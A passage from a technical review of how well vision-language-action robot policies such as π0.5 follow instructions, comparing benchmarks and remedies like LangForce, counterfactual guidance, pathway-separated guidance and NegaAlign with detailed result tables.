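Dalal and colleagues' method connects the VLM's knowledge to the robot's images more directly. It keeps the model's internal states close to those of a frozen copy of the VLM, and trains the model to predict a word for the direction the arm should move. Success with swapped objects rose from 2.3% for the underlying model to 22.6%. With ordinary fine-tuning, a real arm that had learned to pick up a green mug reached for it 90% of the time when the instruction asked for a pink one.

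### Remedies that made little difference in RoboFollow

RoboFollow is a useful test of these remedies because its training data already makes the instruction necessary. Guo and colleagues used the 16 tasks about object properties, such as color and size, to test a stronger VLM, co-training on questions, more demonstrations and more paraphrases. The table gives intent scores in percent. Unless it states otherwise, π0.5 was trained on 50 demonstrations per task and three wordings of each instruction.

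| Model and training | L0: as in training | L1: objects swapped | L2: new words | L3: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 93.6 | 75.7 | 37.8 | 45.8 |
| π0.5, 25 demonstrations per task | 88.4 | 69.8 | 33.5 | 39.8 |
| π0.5, one wording | 93.1 | 72.8 | 31.6 | 41.5 |
| π0.5, five wordings | 93.1 | 79.0 | 32.0 | 53.0 |
| Qwen-GR00T | 67.9 | 6.3 | 31.1 | 14.8 |
| Qwen-GR00T with questions about ordinary photos | 60.1 | 3.5 | 26.4 | 18.9 |
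| Qwen-GR00T with questions about the scene | 68.2 | 0.0 | 21.8 | 0.0 |

Doubling the demonstrations raised every score by 4 to 6 points but left the drop from L0 to L2 at about 55 points. Using five wordings of each instruction instead of one helped at L1 and L3 but not at L2. Paraphrases teach a policy to treat different wordings alike, which doesn't help it distinguish instructions with different meanings, as L2 requires.

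Qwen-GR00T combines a stronger VLM with GR00T's module for generating movements. On its own, this VLM answered 19 of 20 questions about the scene correctly, while the VLM in π0.5 answered at most three. Yet Qwen-GR00T followed instructions much worse than π0.5. It also did worse with the instructions and layouts from training, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the VLM. Differences in earlier robot training may have contributed. But the result shows that a VLM's good answers don't guarantee that a robot built on it will act on them.

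Question-answering data didn't help reliably either. Questions about ordinary photos raised L3 from 14.8% to 18.9% but lowered the other three scores. Questions about the scene itself reduced L1 and L3 to zero.

All of these variants used the same training layouts. Guo and colleagues didn't test more varied layouts, the change most likely to stop a model from associating a sentence with a fixed place. They note that their results don't rule out improvements from broader data or other training procedures.

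### Would broader training solve the problem?

Researchers measured most of these failures after fine-tuning on a small benchmark. LIBERO's four main suites have only 2,000 demonstrations, so a model could follow instructions well after broad training and then lose much of that ability during fine-tuning. *Breaking Lock-In* (2026) describes this as a common result of fine-tuning on little data. In its experiments, general robot policies became tied to the objects or locations in the demonstrations and stopped responding properly to new instructions. To counter this, its method limits how far fine-tuning can change the image encoder and steers the policy at run time.

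Other evidence supports this objection. Watts and Cui found that small changes in wording mattered mainly for tasks in π0.5's fine-tuning data. In Li and colleagues' tests, the GPT-6 agent did far better than policies trained on the benchmark's demonstrations, but this result shows what a general model can understand rather than how well a broadly trained VLA would do.

Broad robot training also seems to prepare a model better for fine-tuning. On the new LangGap tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 21.4% of trials and π0-FAST in 2.7%. π0.5's more varied training mix may explain part of the gap, but the two models also generate movements differently.

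But fine-tuning on a small benchmark can't be the only cause. Zhang and colleagues found that π0 and π0-FAST had stopped connecting an object's name to its new position before any training on LIBERO. π0's own developer reported its failure with the spoon and the bin. Xing and colleagues' three policies, which went for a Coke can instead of a spoon, had trained on the very large Open X-Embodiment collection. In the CAST experiments, the VLA without invented instructions had trained on all 60,000 BridgeDataV2 recordings but succeeded in only 19 of 60 trials with other objects on the table. A large dataset can still contain too few scenes in which the robot needs the instruction to know what to do.

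Physical Intelligence reports that π0.7, a successor to π0.5, follows instructions better. According to Guo and colleagues, it was trained on more diverse data and receives more detailed context along with the instruction. Gerigk and colleagues also mention changes to the model and the training procedure, so it's unclear how much of the improvement came from the data.

Even a model that follows instructions well after broad training could lose some of that ability when a user adapts it to a particular job. The arm in Fang and colleagues' cup experiment acquired its habit from only 22 demonstrations.

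## Strengthening the instruction in the training objective or at run time

Recording demonstrations that make the instruction necessary is slow, so researchers have also tried to improve instruction following with the data and models they already have. Most of these methods compare two predictions for the same image, one made with the instruction and one without it. The difference is an estimate of what the instruction contributes. Lian and colleagues designed LangForce to increase this contribution during training, while guidance methods amplify it when the robot is running.

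### LangForce's two branches

LangForce adds 64 learned tokens, called latent action queries, to the VLM's input. Only the internal states of these tokens go on to the module that generates the movement, so everything the module receives from the VLM has to pass through them. Each token in this VLM can attend only to the tokens before it, which means that the position of the queries determines what they can contain. Training uses two orders:

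- **Image, queries, instruction:** the queries can draw on the image but not on the instruction. The action module learns the prior $p(a\mid v)$, the probability of a movement $a$ given only the image $v$.
- **Image, instruction, queries:** the queries can draw on both, and the action module learns the full policy $\pi(a\mid v,\ell)$, where $\ell$ is the instruction.

Both branches share the same weights. To keep the VLM from learning the scene shortcut in the first branch, training uses that branch's movement errors to correct only the action module. At run time the robot uses only the second branch, so LangForce adds no delay. Training takes longer, but the two branches can share the image processing, and Lian and colleagues call the extra time marginal.

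Their stated aim is to maximize the log-likelihood ratio

$$\log \pi(a\mid v,\ell)-\log p(a\mid v)$$

The ratio is 0 when the instruction doesn't change the probability of the demonstrated movement and positive when it raises that probability. In a scene with ten equally common tasks, each with its own movement, the instruction can raise the probability of the right movement from 0.1 to 1, which gives a ratio of $\log_2 10\approx 3.32$ bits. In a scene with only one task, the ratio is 0 for any policy that fits the demonstrations. Even a perfect version of this objective therefore couldn't reward a policy for using the instruction in scenes where the data makes it redundant.

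### What the LangForce loss rewards

Flow matching doesn't directly provide the probability of a movement, so Lian and colleagues use Bayes' rule to rewrite the ratio as $\log p(\ell\mid a,v)-\log p(\ell\mid v)$. This measures how much the movement helps to predict the instruction once the image is known. A VLM can calculate the probability of a sentence, but the term that the researchers actually compute is

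$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{LLR}}=\log p(\ell\mid v,H^{\text{prior}})-\text{sg}\big(\log p(\ell\mid v)\big)$$

where $H^{\text{prior}}$ stands for the states of the queries in the first branch, and sg ("stop-gradient") means that training treats the second term as a constant. The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L}=(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{post}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}}-\beta\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{LLR}}$$

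with $\lambda=0.3$ and $\beta=0.1$. $\mathcal{L}_{\text{prior}}$ and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{post}}$ are the movement errors of the first and second branches.

This doesn't achieve the stated objective. The states $H^{\text{prior}}$ replace the movement $a$, but the queries in the first branch receive only the image, so their states contain no information about the demonstrated movement beyond what is in the image. In the scene with ten tasks, the best prediction from the image gives each instruction a probability of 0.1, and adding $H^{\text{prior}}$ leaves it at 0.1, so the ratio is 0 instead of 3.32 bits. Since the second term is a constant, training can increase $\mathcal{L}_{\text{LLR}}$ only by predicting the instruction better from the image, which is the association behind the scene shortcut.

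Lian and colleagues tested something very similar as a control, training an ordinary VLA to predict the instruction from the image as an additional task. They warn that this can strengthen the scene shortcut. When asked about LLMs, the resulting model replied with a command to pick up broccoli. Yet LangForce itself did much better than this control on SimplerEnv, the simulator of real robot setups, where each version had 480 trials:

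| Version | Success |
|---|---|
| Ordinary VLA | 55.2% |
| Ordinary VLA that also predicts the instruction | 56.9% |
| Action queries only | 57.5% |
| Both branches, without the ratio term ($\beta=0$) | 61.3% |
| LangForce ($\beta=0.1$) | 66.5% |
| LangForce with a stronger ratio term ($\beta=0.3$) | 61.6% |

The queries and the two branches alone account for about 6 of the 11 points. The ratio term adds another 5 points at its best setting and almost nothing at $\beta=0.3$. It may help by making the queries represent the objects that tasks usually involve, but the experiments don't test this.

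SimplerEnv is also not a direct test of instruction following, because it has four fixed tasks and doesn't pair their scenes with other instructions. On RoboCasa's household tasks, LangForce raised success from 47.8% to 52.6%. But on the six tasks that end with closing a door or drawer, a policy trained without instructions succeeded 54.0% of the time, compared with 50.3% for the ordinary policy and 55.7% for LangForce, so some of LangForce's gain may have little to do with language.

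The real-robot tests are more relevant. After fine-tuning on 100 demonstrations for each of four vegetables in the same scene, a robot had to pick up the vegetable named in the instruction. LangForce succeeded in 97 of 120 trials and the ordinary VLA in 71. With a red block, a color missing from the fine-tuning demonstrations, LangForce succeeded in 9 of 30 trials and the ordinary VLA in 2. These counts measure only overall success, so they don't show whether LangForce chose the right object more often or grasped objects more reliably.

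In LIBERO's Goal suite, Lian and colleagues found that LangForce was worse than the ordinary VLA at predicting the instruction from the image, with an error of 9.47 nats per token compared with 8.51 (a nat is about 1.44 bits). They interpret this as healthy uncertainty about the task. But a model that knew the suite's ten instructions and guessed evenly among them would have an error of only $\ln 10\approx 2.3$ nats for the whole sentence. Both models predict the instructions very badly, so the comparison is weak evidence about whether either has the right amount of uncertainty.

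LangForce didn't help on RoboFollow. Guo and colleagues compared it with Qwen-GR00T, which has the same kind of VLM and action module, on the 16 tasks about object properties. With the instructions and layouts from training, LangForce's intent score was 65.1% and Qwen-GR00T's was 67.9%. Both scored 6.3% when objects swapped places. With new combinations of words, LangForce scored 18.6% and Qwen-GR00T 31.1%. When both the words and the layout changed, LangForce scored 0.0% and Qwen-GR00T 14.8%. The last two differences are clear declines, though Guo and colleagues call the changes marginal.

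They suggest that LangForce strengthens the statistical link between text and movement without teaching the model what the words mean. This would be a limitation even if the loss worked as intended. In a scene with ten tasks, a policy that treats each sentence as a label for a remembered movement can achieve the full 3.32 bits, just like one that understands the sentences.

### Exaggerating the effect of the instruction

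Fang and colleagues developed Counterfactual Action Guidance (CAG), which leaves the VLA's weights unchanged. It adapts classifier-free guidance, a technique that image generators use to follow a text prompt more closely. At each replan, CAG predicts one chunk of movement with the instruction, $a_c$, and one without it, $a_u$, and combines them:

$$a=a_u+\omega\,(a_c-a_u)$$

With $\omega=1$, this is the VLA's ordinary prediction. Larger values exaggerate the change that the instruction makes.

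In an invented one-dimensional example, negative values move the arm toward the usual object and positive values move it toward the requested one. Suppose the action is $a_u=-1$ without the instruction and $a_c=-0.4$ with it. The instruction shifts the action by 0.6 toward the requested object, but the arm still moves toward the usual one. CAG gives $a=-1+0.6\,\omega$, so the arm moves toward the requested object only when $\omega$ exceeds about 1.67. With $\omega=1.5$, which Fang and colleagues use for π0.5, the result is −0.1. With $\omega=3$, their setting for OpenVLA-OFT, it is 0.8. If the instruction had no effect, $a_c$ and $a_u$ would be equal and no value of $\omega$ would help.

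CAG has two versions. The training-free version gets $a_u$ by giving the same VLA a blank instruction. The trained version gets it from a second policy that learned from the same demonstrations without instructions. The table gives average percentages on LIBERO-CF, whose instructions call for a different task in a familiar scene. Each cell lists the result without guidance, then with the training-free version, then with the trained version.

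| Model | Touched the requested object | Completed the new task | Completed the old task |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-OFT | 4.7 / 5.8 / 11.3 | 0.4 / 0.9 / 2.1 | 78.6 / 76.3 / 41.0 |
| π0 | 28.8 / 31.9 / 37.3 | 9.6 / 9.6 / 10.4 | 45.0 / 27.6 / 25.8 |
| π0.5 | 30.8 / 40.5 / 46.3 | 13.2 / 16.8 / 21.7 | 60.9 / 43.5 / 36.2 |
| X-VLA | 37.3 / 39.7 / 41.0 | 13.8 / 19.5 / 17.1 | 39.3 / 42.6 / 31.1 |

Guidance stops the old task more often than it produces the new one. With the trained version, π0.5 completed the old task 24.7 points less often but the new task only 8.5 points more often. For OpenVLA-OFT, the old task fell by 37.6 points and the new task rose by 1.7. An arm can move away from its usual target without being able to find or grasp the requested one, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that guidance can't give a model a skill it lacks.

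The trained version usually works better, probably because a blank instruction can disrupt a VLA that always received a sentence in training. The difference $a_c-a_u$ then reflects that disruption as well as the instruction. Image generators avoid the problem by leaving some prompts blank during training, but a similar approach made a robot policy worse at following instructions. When Fang and colleagues fine-tuned π0.5 with randomly dropped instructions and then applied guidance, it touched the requested object in only 9.5% of CF-Spatial trials, compared with 39.3% for the unmodified model. In scenes with one usual task, the blank examples are about as easy to fit as the others, so they may teach the policy to act without using the instruction.

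Fang and colleagues report that, on real robots, the trained version raised the rate of going for the requested object by 9.4 points on average and task success by 17.2 points. The effect varied by scene. When asked for the mustard or the Pringles, π0.5 went for the requested object in all 20 trials, up from 14. With the three identical cups, it went to the left cup when asked in 3 of 10 trials, up from 2, and to the right cup in 4, up from 3. In most of the remaining trials, it still went to the middle cup.

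A further experiment allows a comparison with simply adding data. The robot had 20 demonstrations of each scene's usual task and zero, one or two of each alternative. These are the combined successes for the left cup, the right cup, putting a cup on a plate and putting one in a basket, with ten trials each:

| Demonstrations per alternative | Without guidance | With guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
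| 1 | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

A second demonstration helped about as much as guidance, and combining the two worked best. Without demonstrations, guidance led to eight successes, all with the plate.

The training-free version increases the time to predict a chunk from 80 to 127 milliseconds. The trained version takes 133 milliseconds and increases memory use from 8.5 to 16.5 GB. Training its second policy for LIBERO takes about three hours on eight H100 GPUs.

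### When the robot was already right

CAG applies at every replan, even when the instruction and the habit agree. Rearranging its formula shows the effect on a movement that was already correct:

$$a=a_c+(\omega-1)(a_c-a_u)$$

If $a_c$ is right, the second term pushes the arm past it.

Zhang and colleagues found that the training-free version lowered π0.5's success on the original LIBERO tasks from 96.7% to 87.7%. Success fell by about 5 points in both Spatial and Object, 7 in Goal and 19 in Long. One Long task fell from 70% to 8%. Fang and colleagues found no such loss with the trained version on a real robot. In the four scenes that tested whether the robot could tell objects or positions apart, it completed the usual task 34 times out of 40 without guidance and 36 out of 40 with it. The two results come from different versions of CAG and different tasks, so it isn't clear how much a separately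 trained $a_u$ would help on LIBERO.

The damage was much worse on RoboFollow. Guo and colleagues applied guidance to π0.5 on the tasks about object properties. The intent scores are in percent:

| Guidance | L0: as in training | L1: objects swapped | L2: new words | L3: both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6 | 75.7 | 37.8 | 45.8 |
| $\omega=1.2$ | 55.9 | 50.4 | 31.2 | 31.2 |
| $\omega=1.5$ | 43.6 | 37.8 | 28.6 | 24.6 |

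Even mild guidance lowered π0.5's score by almost 38 points on instructions and layouts it had seen in training. Guo and colleagues attribute this drop to the prediction the model makes without the instruction. That prediction is stable in most of LIBERO, where the scene suggests one task, but in RoboFollow it is only a guess among 16 tasks.

For example, suppose the correct movement is 0.2 and the policy predicts it when given the instruction. If its prediction without the instruction is 1, guidance with $\omega=1.5$ gives $0.2+0.5\,(0.2-1)=-0.2$. If the prediction without the instruction is −1 at the next replan, the result is 0.8. The prediction with the instruction is right both times, but guidance pushes the arm first one way and then the other. Guo and colleagues did observe erratic movements.

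Their explanation can't account for all the results, because CAG did the most harm in LIBERO's Long suite even though the scene there nearly always reveals the task. In longer tasks, small overshoots probably have more chances to cause failure.

### How guidance can strengthen a remembered place

CAG can also make an instruction shortcut worse. The masking experiment on π0.5 showed that the route through the image leads the arm toward a moved object, while the direct route from the instruction to the action tokens often pulls it back to where the object stood in training. Removing the instruction removes both effects, so the difference $a_c-a_u$ includes both.

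Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the requested object is at +1 but was at −1 during training. Without an instruction, the arm stays at 0. With the instruction, the image route contributes +0.3 and the direct route −0.5, so the prediction is −0.2. CAG with $\omega=3$ triples both contributions, which moves the prediction to −0.6, farther from the object and closer to its training position.

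Zhang and colleagues saw this happen with the alphabet soup. When they swapped its position with another object's, the unmodified π0.5 reached the soup in 21 of 50 trials. With CAG, it reached the soup in 5, and most of its other grasps were of the butter, which now stood where the soup had been in training. CAG did help with the orange juice. Across all ten objects, the reach rate rose from 22.0% to 26.6%, but task success barely changed.

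Whether CAG helps therefore depends on which habit it has to overcome. If the arm tends to reach for the scene's usual object, CAG can redirect it even when the model only associates the new request with a remembered place. But if the arm's mistake is going to that remembered place, strengthening the whole instruction may make the mistake more likely.

A similar concern applies to IGAR, which Zhang and colleagues describe as a training-free method that redirects attention toward the instruction tokens. Making image tokens attend more to an object's name may mark the object more clearly, but making action tokens attend more to the instruction directly may strengthen the pull toward a remembered location. Zhang and colleagues didn't include IGAR in their comparison, so it isn't known how well it works when objects are moved.

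### Adjusting the two routes separately

Zhang and colleagues' own method, Pathway-Separated Guidance (PSG), strengthens the image route and suppresses the direct one. At each of the ten steps of π0.5's flow matching, PSG replaces the predicted velocity $v$ with

$$\tilde v=v+a\,v_g-b\,v_d$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are fixed weights, and the other two terms measure what each route contributes:

$$v_g=v-v[\text{image}\nrightarrow\text{names}],\qquad v_d=v-v[\text{action}\nrightarrow\text{instruction}]$$

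The brackets show which attention PSG blocks. For $v_g$, image tokens from the main camera can't attend to the names of objects in the instruction. For $v_d$, action tokens can't attend to the instruction. Each term is the change in velocity from leaving its route open. Zhang and colleagues use $a=5$ and $b=1$, which removes the direct route's contribution and adds five times the image route's. They leave the gripper's opening and closing unchanged.

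In the example with the moved object, if the contributions simply add up, removing the direct route's −0.5 changes the prediction from −0.2 to +0.3. Adding the image route's contribution only once more gives +0.6, so the arm now heads for the object. The following results are for π0.5, in percent:

| Test | Measure | No guidance | CAG, training-free | PSG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects moved, Object suite | Reach | 22.0 | 26.6 | 52.6 |
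| | Success | 16.6 | 16.4 | 40.8 |
| Objects moved, average of three suites | Reach | 62.6 | 61.1 | 76.5 |
| | Success | 31.7 | 29.6 | 44.7 |
| Different request, average of three suites | Reach | 44.6 | 47.7 | 50.4 |
| | Success | 29.6 | 32.1 | 34.3 |
| Original LIBERO tasks | Success | 96.7 | 87.7 | 95.2 |

PSG more than doubles both rates for moved objects in the Object suite, with little loss in performance on the original tasks. It helps less when the request changes but the scene stays the same.

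Zhang and colleagues chose the two weights using some of the tasks and starting positions that also appear in these results. On the 280 Object trials that used neither those tasks nor those starting positions, the reach rate rose from 18.2% to 42.5% and the success rate from 13.9% to 28.2%. The gain is smaller but still large. The exact weight on the image route, $a$, matters little. In a separate set of 200 trials, π0.5 reached the object 42 times without guidance and between 98 and 107 times with $a$ set to 1, 2, 5 or 8. Strengthening only the image route gave 89 reaches, and suppressing only the direct route gave 75.

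PSG's effect varies widely between objects, which the averages don't show. It raised the number of trials in which π0.5 reached the moved milk from 0 to 46 out of 50. Even with PSG, π0.5 never reached the salad dressing, the BBQ sauce or the ketchup, and it reached the tomato sauce only once. The name "BBQ sauce" doesn't draw the model's attention to the right part of the image, so PSG has no reliable signal to strengthen. The same limitation appears with π0, where PSG raised the number of reaches only from 0 to 6 in 500 trials, and none of the six led to success.

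PSG also requires a network in which image tokens can attend to the instruction. They can't in VLAs such as MolmoAct2, so blocking that attention would change nothing and $v_g$ would always be 0.

The signal may be too weak even when it points the right way. π0.5 with PSG reached half of the objects in the Goal suite that had moved more than 30 cm. When Zhang and colleagues replaced $v_g$ with a push toward the object's true position, it reached 81%. A robot in use wouldn't have the true position, but the result suggests that a better estimate of the object's direction could prevent many of the remaining failures.

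PSG needs no further training, but it requires a second pass over the images and instruction for each chunk, and three velocity predictions at each step instead of one. Predicting a chunk takes about 0.25 seconds, compared with 0.15 to 0.17 seconds for π0.5 alone and 0.24 seconds with CAG.

### Combining guidance with paraphrases

*Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models* combines guidance with changes to training. Its method, Residual Semantic Steering, has a language model write many versions of each instruction and trains the policy to make the same movement for all of them. At run time, it uses almost the same formula as CAG, but applies it to the score $s$ that the policy gives a movement:

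$$s(a\mid o,\varnothing)+\gamma\,\big[s(a\mid o,\ell)-s(a\mid o,\varnothing)\big]$$

Here $o$ is the robot's observation, $\varnothing$ means no instruction, and $\gamma$ plays the role of $\omega$.

The largest gains from the guidance part come when the instruction is missing or damaged. With blank instructions, π0's success on LIBERO rose from 25.2% to 63.4%. The formula can't explain this gain, because the two scores should be the same when the instruction is blank, so their difference is 0 and $\gamma$ has no effect. Some other change must be responsible, perhaps in how the policy was trained to handle missing text. Greater success with a blank instruction isn't evidence of better instruction following.

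Training on paraphrases helped π0 follow reworded instructions more than guidance did. In *Stable Language Guidance for Vision-Language-Action Models*, π0's average success on five kinds of rewording rose from 45.1% to 49.3% with guidance, 66.8% with paraphrase training and 65.5% with both. The hardest kind described objects indirectly, for example by calling a wine bottle a sealed container for "grape-based drinks". Paraphrase training raised π0's success on these from 7.4% to 28.0%, while π0.5 stayed at about 30% with or without it. On new combinations of familiar objects, guidance lowered π0.5's average success from 49.7% to 48.0%, while paraphrase training raised it to 55.7%.

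Zhang and colleagues tested a version of π0.5 that its developers had fine-tuned for this method. When objects in the Object suite were moved, it reached the right one in 78.8% of trials and succeeded in 54.8%, well above PSG's results. PSG did better in the Goal suite, with a reach rate of 87.0% compared with 66.8%.

The Object result is surprising because this method, like CAG, strengthens the whole instruction, so it should also strengthen remembered places. The special fine-tuning may have weakened the instruction shortcut before guidance was applied. Running the same model with guidance switched off would show how much of the improvement comes from training.

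## Directions about manner, prohibitions, corrections and stopping

Operators often need to specify more than the task. They may ask for a tool "but not the knife", or they may need to correct a moving robot, give it a new task or tell it to stop. A robot can finish the right task and still break a condition that came with it, which can't happen with a simple request.

### Finishing the task the wrong way

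In *RoboInF*, Guo, Huang and colleagues (2026) scored completion and compliance separately. Their benchmark has eight simulated tasks for a two-armed robot, which attempts 6 to 12 different instructions from each starting state. In one task, the robot carries a bottle past a divider, and the instruction specifies which of two arms and which of three routes to use, giving six combinations. The researchers used a starting state only if a scripted expert had carried out every instruction from it, so every request is feasible.

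A trial counts as completed if it ends in the required state. It counts as fully compliant only if the robot also met every other condition in the instruction. The table shows both rates, in percent, for π0.5 and two world-action models after training on 2,520 of the benchmark's demonstrations.

| Task | Conditions beyond the end state | π0.5: completed / fully compliant | OpenWAM | LingBot-VA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
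| Shake bottle | Arm, kind of shake, exactly three shakes, steady holding pose | 99.0 / 1.9 | 100.0 / 0.0 | 100.0 / 0.0 |
| Carry bottle past divider | Arm, route | 100.0 / 45.6 | 92.1 / 62.3 | 100.0 / 63.2 |
| Press three buttons | Arm, order | 92.6 / 62.0 | 71.3 / 1.9 | 77.8 / 56.5 |
| Turn on a switch | Arm, other switches undisturbed | 88.2 / 69.6 | 88.2 / 8.8 | 92.2 / 3.9 |
| Place bottle | Arm, other bottle undisturbed | 87.5 / 76.9 | 100.0 / 100.0 | 99.0 / 99.0 |
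| Sort blocks | Order | 99.1 / 97.2 | 83.3 / 74.1 | 67.6 / 34.3 |
| Orient fan | Arm | 50.0 / 50.0 | 13.5 / 13.5 | 16.3 / 16.3 |
| Open laptop | Where to touch the lid | 17.9 / 16.2 | 12.0 / 11.1 | 70.1 / 64.1 |
| Average | | 79.3 / 52.4 | 70.0 / 34.0 | 77.9 / 42.2 |

On average, π0.5 completed 79.3% of the tasks but met every condition in only 52.4%. The "Shake bottle" task alone accounts for almost half of that gap. To complete it, the robot has to end up holding the bottle horizontally or vertically, as instructed. π0.5 did so in 99.0% of trials but almost never met every condition.

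The scores don't show which condition π0.5 broke, but counting is a likely problem. π0.5 plans each movement from the current images and the arm's current position, and a bottle looks much the same after one shake as after two. Sorting blocks also requires a sequence, but the blocks already in the bins show how far the robot has got, and π0.5 followed the order in 97.2% of trials. Memory alone doesn't solve the problem, since LingBot-VA keeps a history of earlier images and never fully complied on "Shake bottle" either.

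The instruction did influence how π0.5 moved. A robot that always used the same arm and route past the divider would comply in about 17% of trials, and π0.5 complied in 45.6%. But a robot can become less compliant and still complete the task. When the researchers changed only the textures, backgrounds and lighting, π0.5 still pressed all three buttons in 80.6% of trials, while its full compliance on that task fell from 62.0% to 17.6%. On the divider task, the same change raised compliance to 57.9%.

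### Corrections after a failure

When a robot fails, a person might tell it to move further left or to lower the gripper before closing it. Park, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do VLAs Really Follow Instructions?*, tested whether such corrections help. They collected failed trials from five VLAs in SimplerEnv and had a VLM watch each one and write a correction of one or two sentences. They then repeated each trial from the same starting state in three ways:

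- **Retry:** the original instruction with new random noise in the policy.
- **Correction:** the original noise, with the correction added to the instruction.
- **Inverted correction:** the original noise, with a correction that says the opposite, such as "right" instead of "left".

| Models | Failed trials | Retry | Correction | Inverted correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0, InternVLA-M1, QwenGR00T | 390 | 28.2% | 12.8% | 11.8% |
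| InstructVLA, LangForce | 294 | 11.2% | 6.8% | 3.4% |

Trying again without a correction worked best for all five models. That comparison is somewhat unfair to the corrections, because the trials with corrections kept the random noise that had led to the failure. Comparing corrections with inverted corrections avoids this problem, and it showed no statistically significant difference for any model. Some corrections were wrong, but 44 of the 50 that the researchers checked by hand matched the actual failure.

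Live help was no better. When a VLM watched the robot and added a correction only after it detected a failure, average success fell by about 1 point in both groups. When it gave the robot a new step-by-step instruction at every check, success fell by 13 points in the first group and 17 in the second.

Park and colleagues suspect the training data is the cause. A demonstration usually has one instruction from start to finish, such as "put the carrot on the plate", so the policy never learns what "move left" or "close the gripper" means for its next movement. To test this, they added about 273,000 sentences describing the movements in individual segments of existing demonstrations, then fine-tuned all five models.

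The models did learn to respond to directions. In about 84% of trials, the arm moved further in the stated direction after a correction than after the inverted correction, compared with about 53% for models given the same additional training without the new sentences and 50% by chance. Corrections also rescued more failed trials, 12.1% instead of 5.9%, but a simple retry rescued 14.4%, and an arm that moves in the stated direction can still miss the object.

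### Conditions that were rare in training

Park and colleagues then built SIMPLER-IN, a set of three tasks in which the robot needs the added direction to do the right thing. It has to grasp the green or the orange end of a carrot, put a spoon on the near or the far half of a towel, or approach a carrot from the side not blocked by a transparent barrier. The cameras can't see the barrier, so the robot can tell which side is open only from the instruction.

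Among completed trials, the models trained with the additional sentences grasped the correct end 35.3% of the time and chose the correct half of the towel 44.4% of the time. A robot that ignored the direction would be correct 50% of the time. In the barrier task, every successful attempt by every model passed over the barrier. The additional sentences mostly described directions of movement and rarely mentioned parts of objects or sides of approach, so the training taught the models little about these conditions. Each model had only 24 trials per task, and an invisible barrier is an unusually hard test.

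*MolmoSpaces-CommonSense* (Guru, Argus and colleagues, 2026) found a similar weakness in five policies that had no training on the benchmark. In one task, the robot has to pick up an object by the appropriate part, such as the handle of a hot pan. The policies succeeded in 9.4% to 26.6% of trials, and in about twice as many if grasping any part counted, so poor grasping explains only some of the failures. They did about equally well when told to "pick up the pan", "pick up the hot pan" or "pick up the pan by the handle". All five had been fine-tuned on DROID, a collection of real robot recordings whose instructions almost never specify where to grasp.

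Training on such conditions helps models follow the trained instructions but may not help with new ones. Guo and colleagues' RoboFollow includes tasks that specify a point to pass through and a final orientation. π0.5 completed most of these tasks when given instructions from training, but none when the instructions combined familiar points and orientations in new ways, with the objects in the same places. The best of the nine models completed 2.0% of the tasks with new combinations.

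### Prohibitions

In *Tell Robot What Not to Do*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested instructions that rule something out, such as "place any food except the chips on the plate". Their benchmark, NegaBench, pairs each of these with ordinary instructions for the same scene. A trial succeeds only if the robot completes the task without using anything the instruction excludes.

| Model, trained on ordinary instructions | Ordinary instructions | Instructions with an exclusion |
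|---|---|---|
| GR00T | 71.1% | 1.1% |
| π0 | 68.2% | 15.4% |
| π0.5 | 92.8% | 2.6% |

On a real robot arm, π0.5 succeeded in 91.6% of trials with ordinary instructions and 12.4% of trials when the instructions excluded something. In a cooking task, it failed all 50 trials with an exclusion.

The robots' success with ordinary instructions shows that they could do the tasks. If π0.5 were choosing at random between a few objects, it would probably succeed far more often than 2.6% of the time. A likely explanation is that naming the chips sends the arm to them, although these success rates don't show how often that happened.

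The researchers' remedy, NegaAlign, needs no new robot demonstrations. It starts with a recording of an allowed action, such as putting a hamburger on the plate, and pairs it with "any food except the chips". Small layers added to the VLM then change its internal state $h$ for each word of the instruction:

$$\tilde h = h+g\,\Delta h$$

Here $\Delta h$ is a learned change that moves the meaning toward "hamburger". The gate $g$ should be close to 1 for an instruction with an exclusion and close to 0 for an ordinary one, so that ordinary instructions stay the same. The method also trains the image tokens to respond as they would to the hamburger instruction. This second part matters most, since π0.5's success with exclusions was 21.4% without it and 88.5% with the full method. That fits the evidence from inside π0.5 that the instruction can guide the arm to the right object through the image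 tokens.

On the real arm, the success rate for instructions with exclusions rose to 88.8%, and ordinary instructions worked about as well as before. In simulation, the method did almost as well as training on demonstrations of the exclusions, which reached 88.6% but took about 180 hours instead of 5. However, Li and colleagues designed the method to adapt a policy to a given set of exclusions. A policy could do well on that set by learning that one particular sentence means "hamburger", so the result doesn't show that it would follow a new exclusion.

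RoboFollow has a group of tasks that test simple logic, including "not", "first do this, then that" and "if". On these tasks, π0.5's intent score, which measures whether it goes for the right thing, was 84.1% with the instructions and layouts from training. It fell to between 22.9% and 34.0% when the words, the layout or both changed.

A separate VLM can also turn the prohibition into an ordinary request before the robot acts. With a small VLM, π0.5 succeeded on 55.7% of the exclusions, but its success with ordinary instructions fell to 71.6%, probably because the VLM sometimes rewrote those incorrectly too. A person who can see the scene could rewrite the prohibition more reliably, by asking for the hamburger instead of ruling out the chips.

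### Requests that the robot can't carry out

An operator may also ask for something that isn't there or something the robot can't do. Ideally, the robot would stay still and report the problem. In *VLA Policies Do Not Know When Not to Act*, Jang, Choi and colleagues (2026) checked whether robots stay still. They tested six fine-tuned models, from 200 starting states each, on LIBERO's Goal suite, in which ten tasks share one scene. They counted a robot as still only if it touched nothing, completed nothing and moved its arm less than 5 cm.

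With an empty instruction, all six models moved in every trial, and five of them completed one of the ten tasks in 30.5% to 94.0% of trials. π0.5 had the highest rate, but it did the task the tester had in mind in only 9.0% of trials. The usual success rate of about 10% for a blank instruction in this suite therefore doesn't show that π0.5 nearly always completed one of the tasks.

Impossible requests had much the same effect. Jang and colleagues gave two versions of GR00T N1.7 instructions such as "eat the cream cheese" and "paint the cabinet red". Neither version ever stayed still, and they completed some unrequested task in 61.0% and 73.0% of trials. When the instruction named an object that wasn't in the scene, the one version tested this way completed a task in 63.5% of trials. The instructions strongly influenced which task the robot did, but not whether it did one. When the same two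 versions received a feasible instruction for a different task in the same scene, they carried it out in 92.0% and 96.0% of trials.

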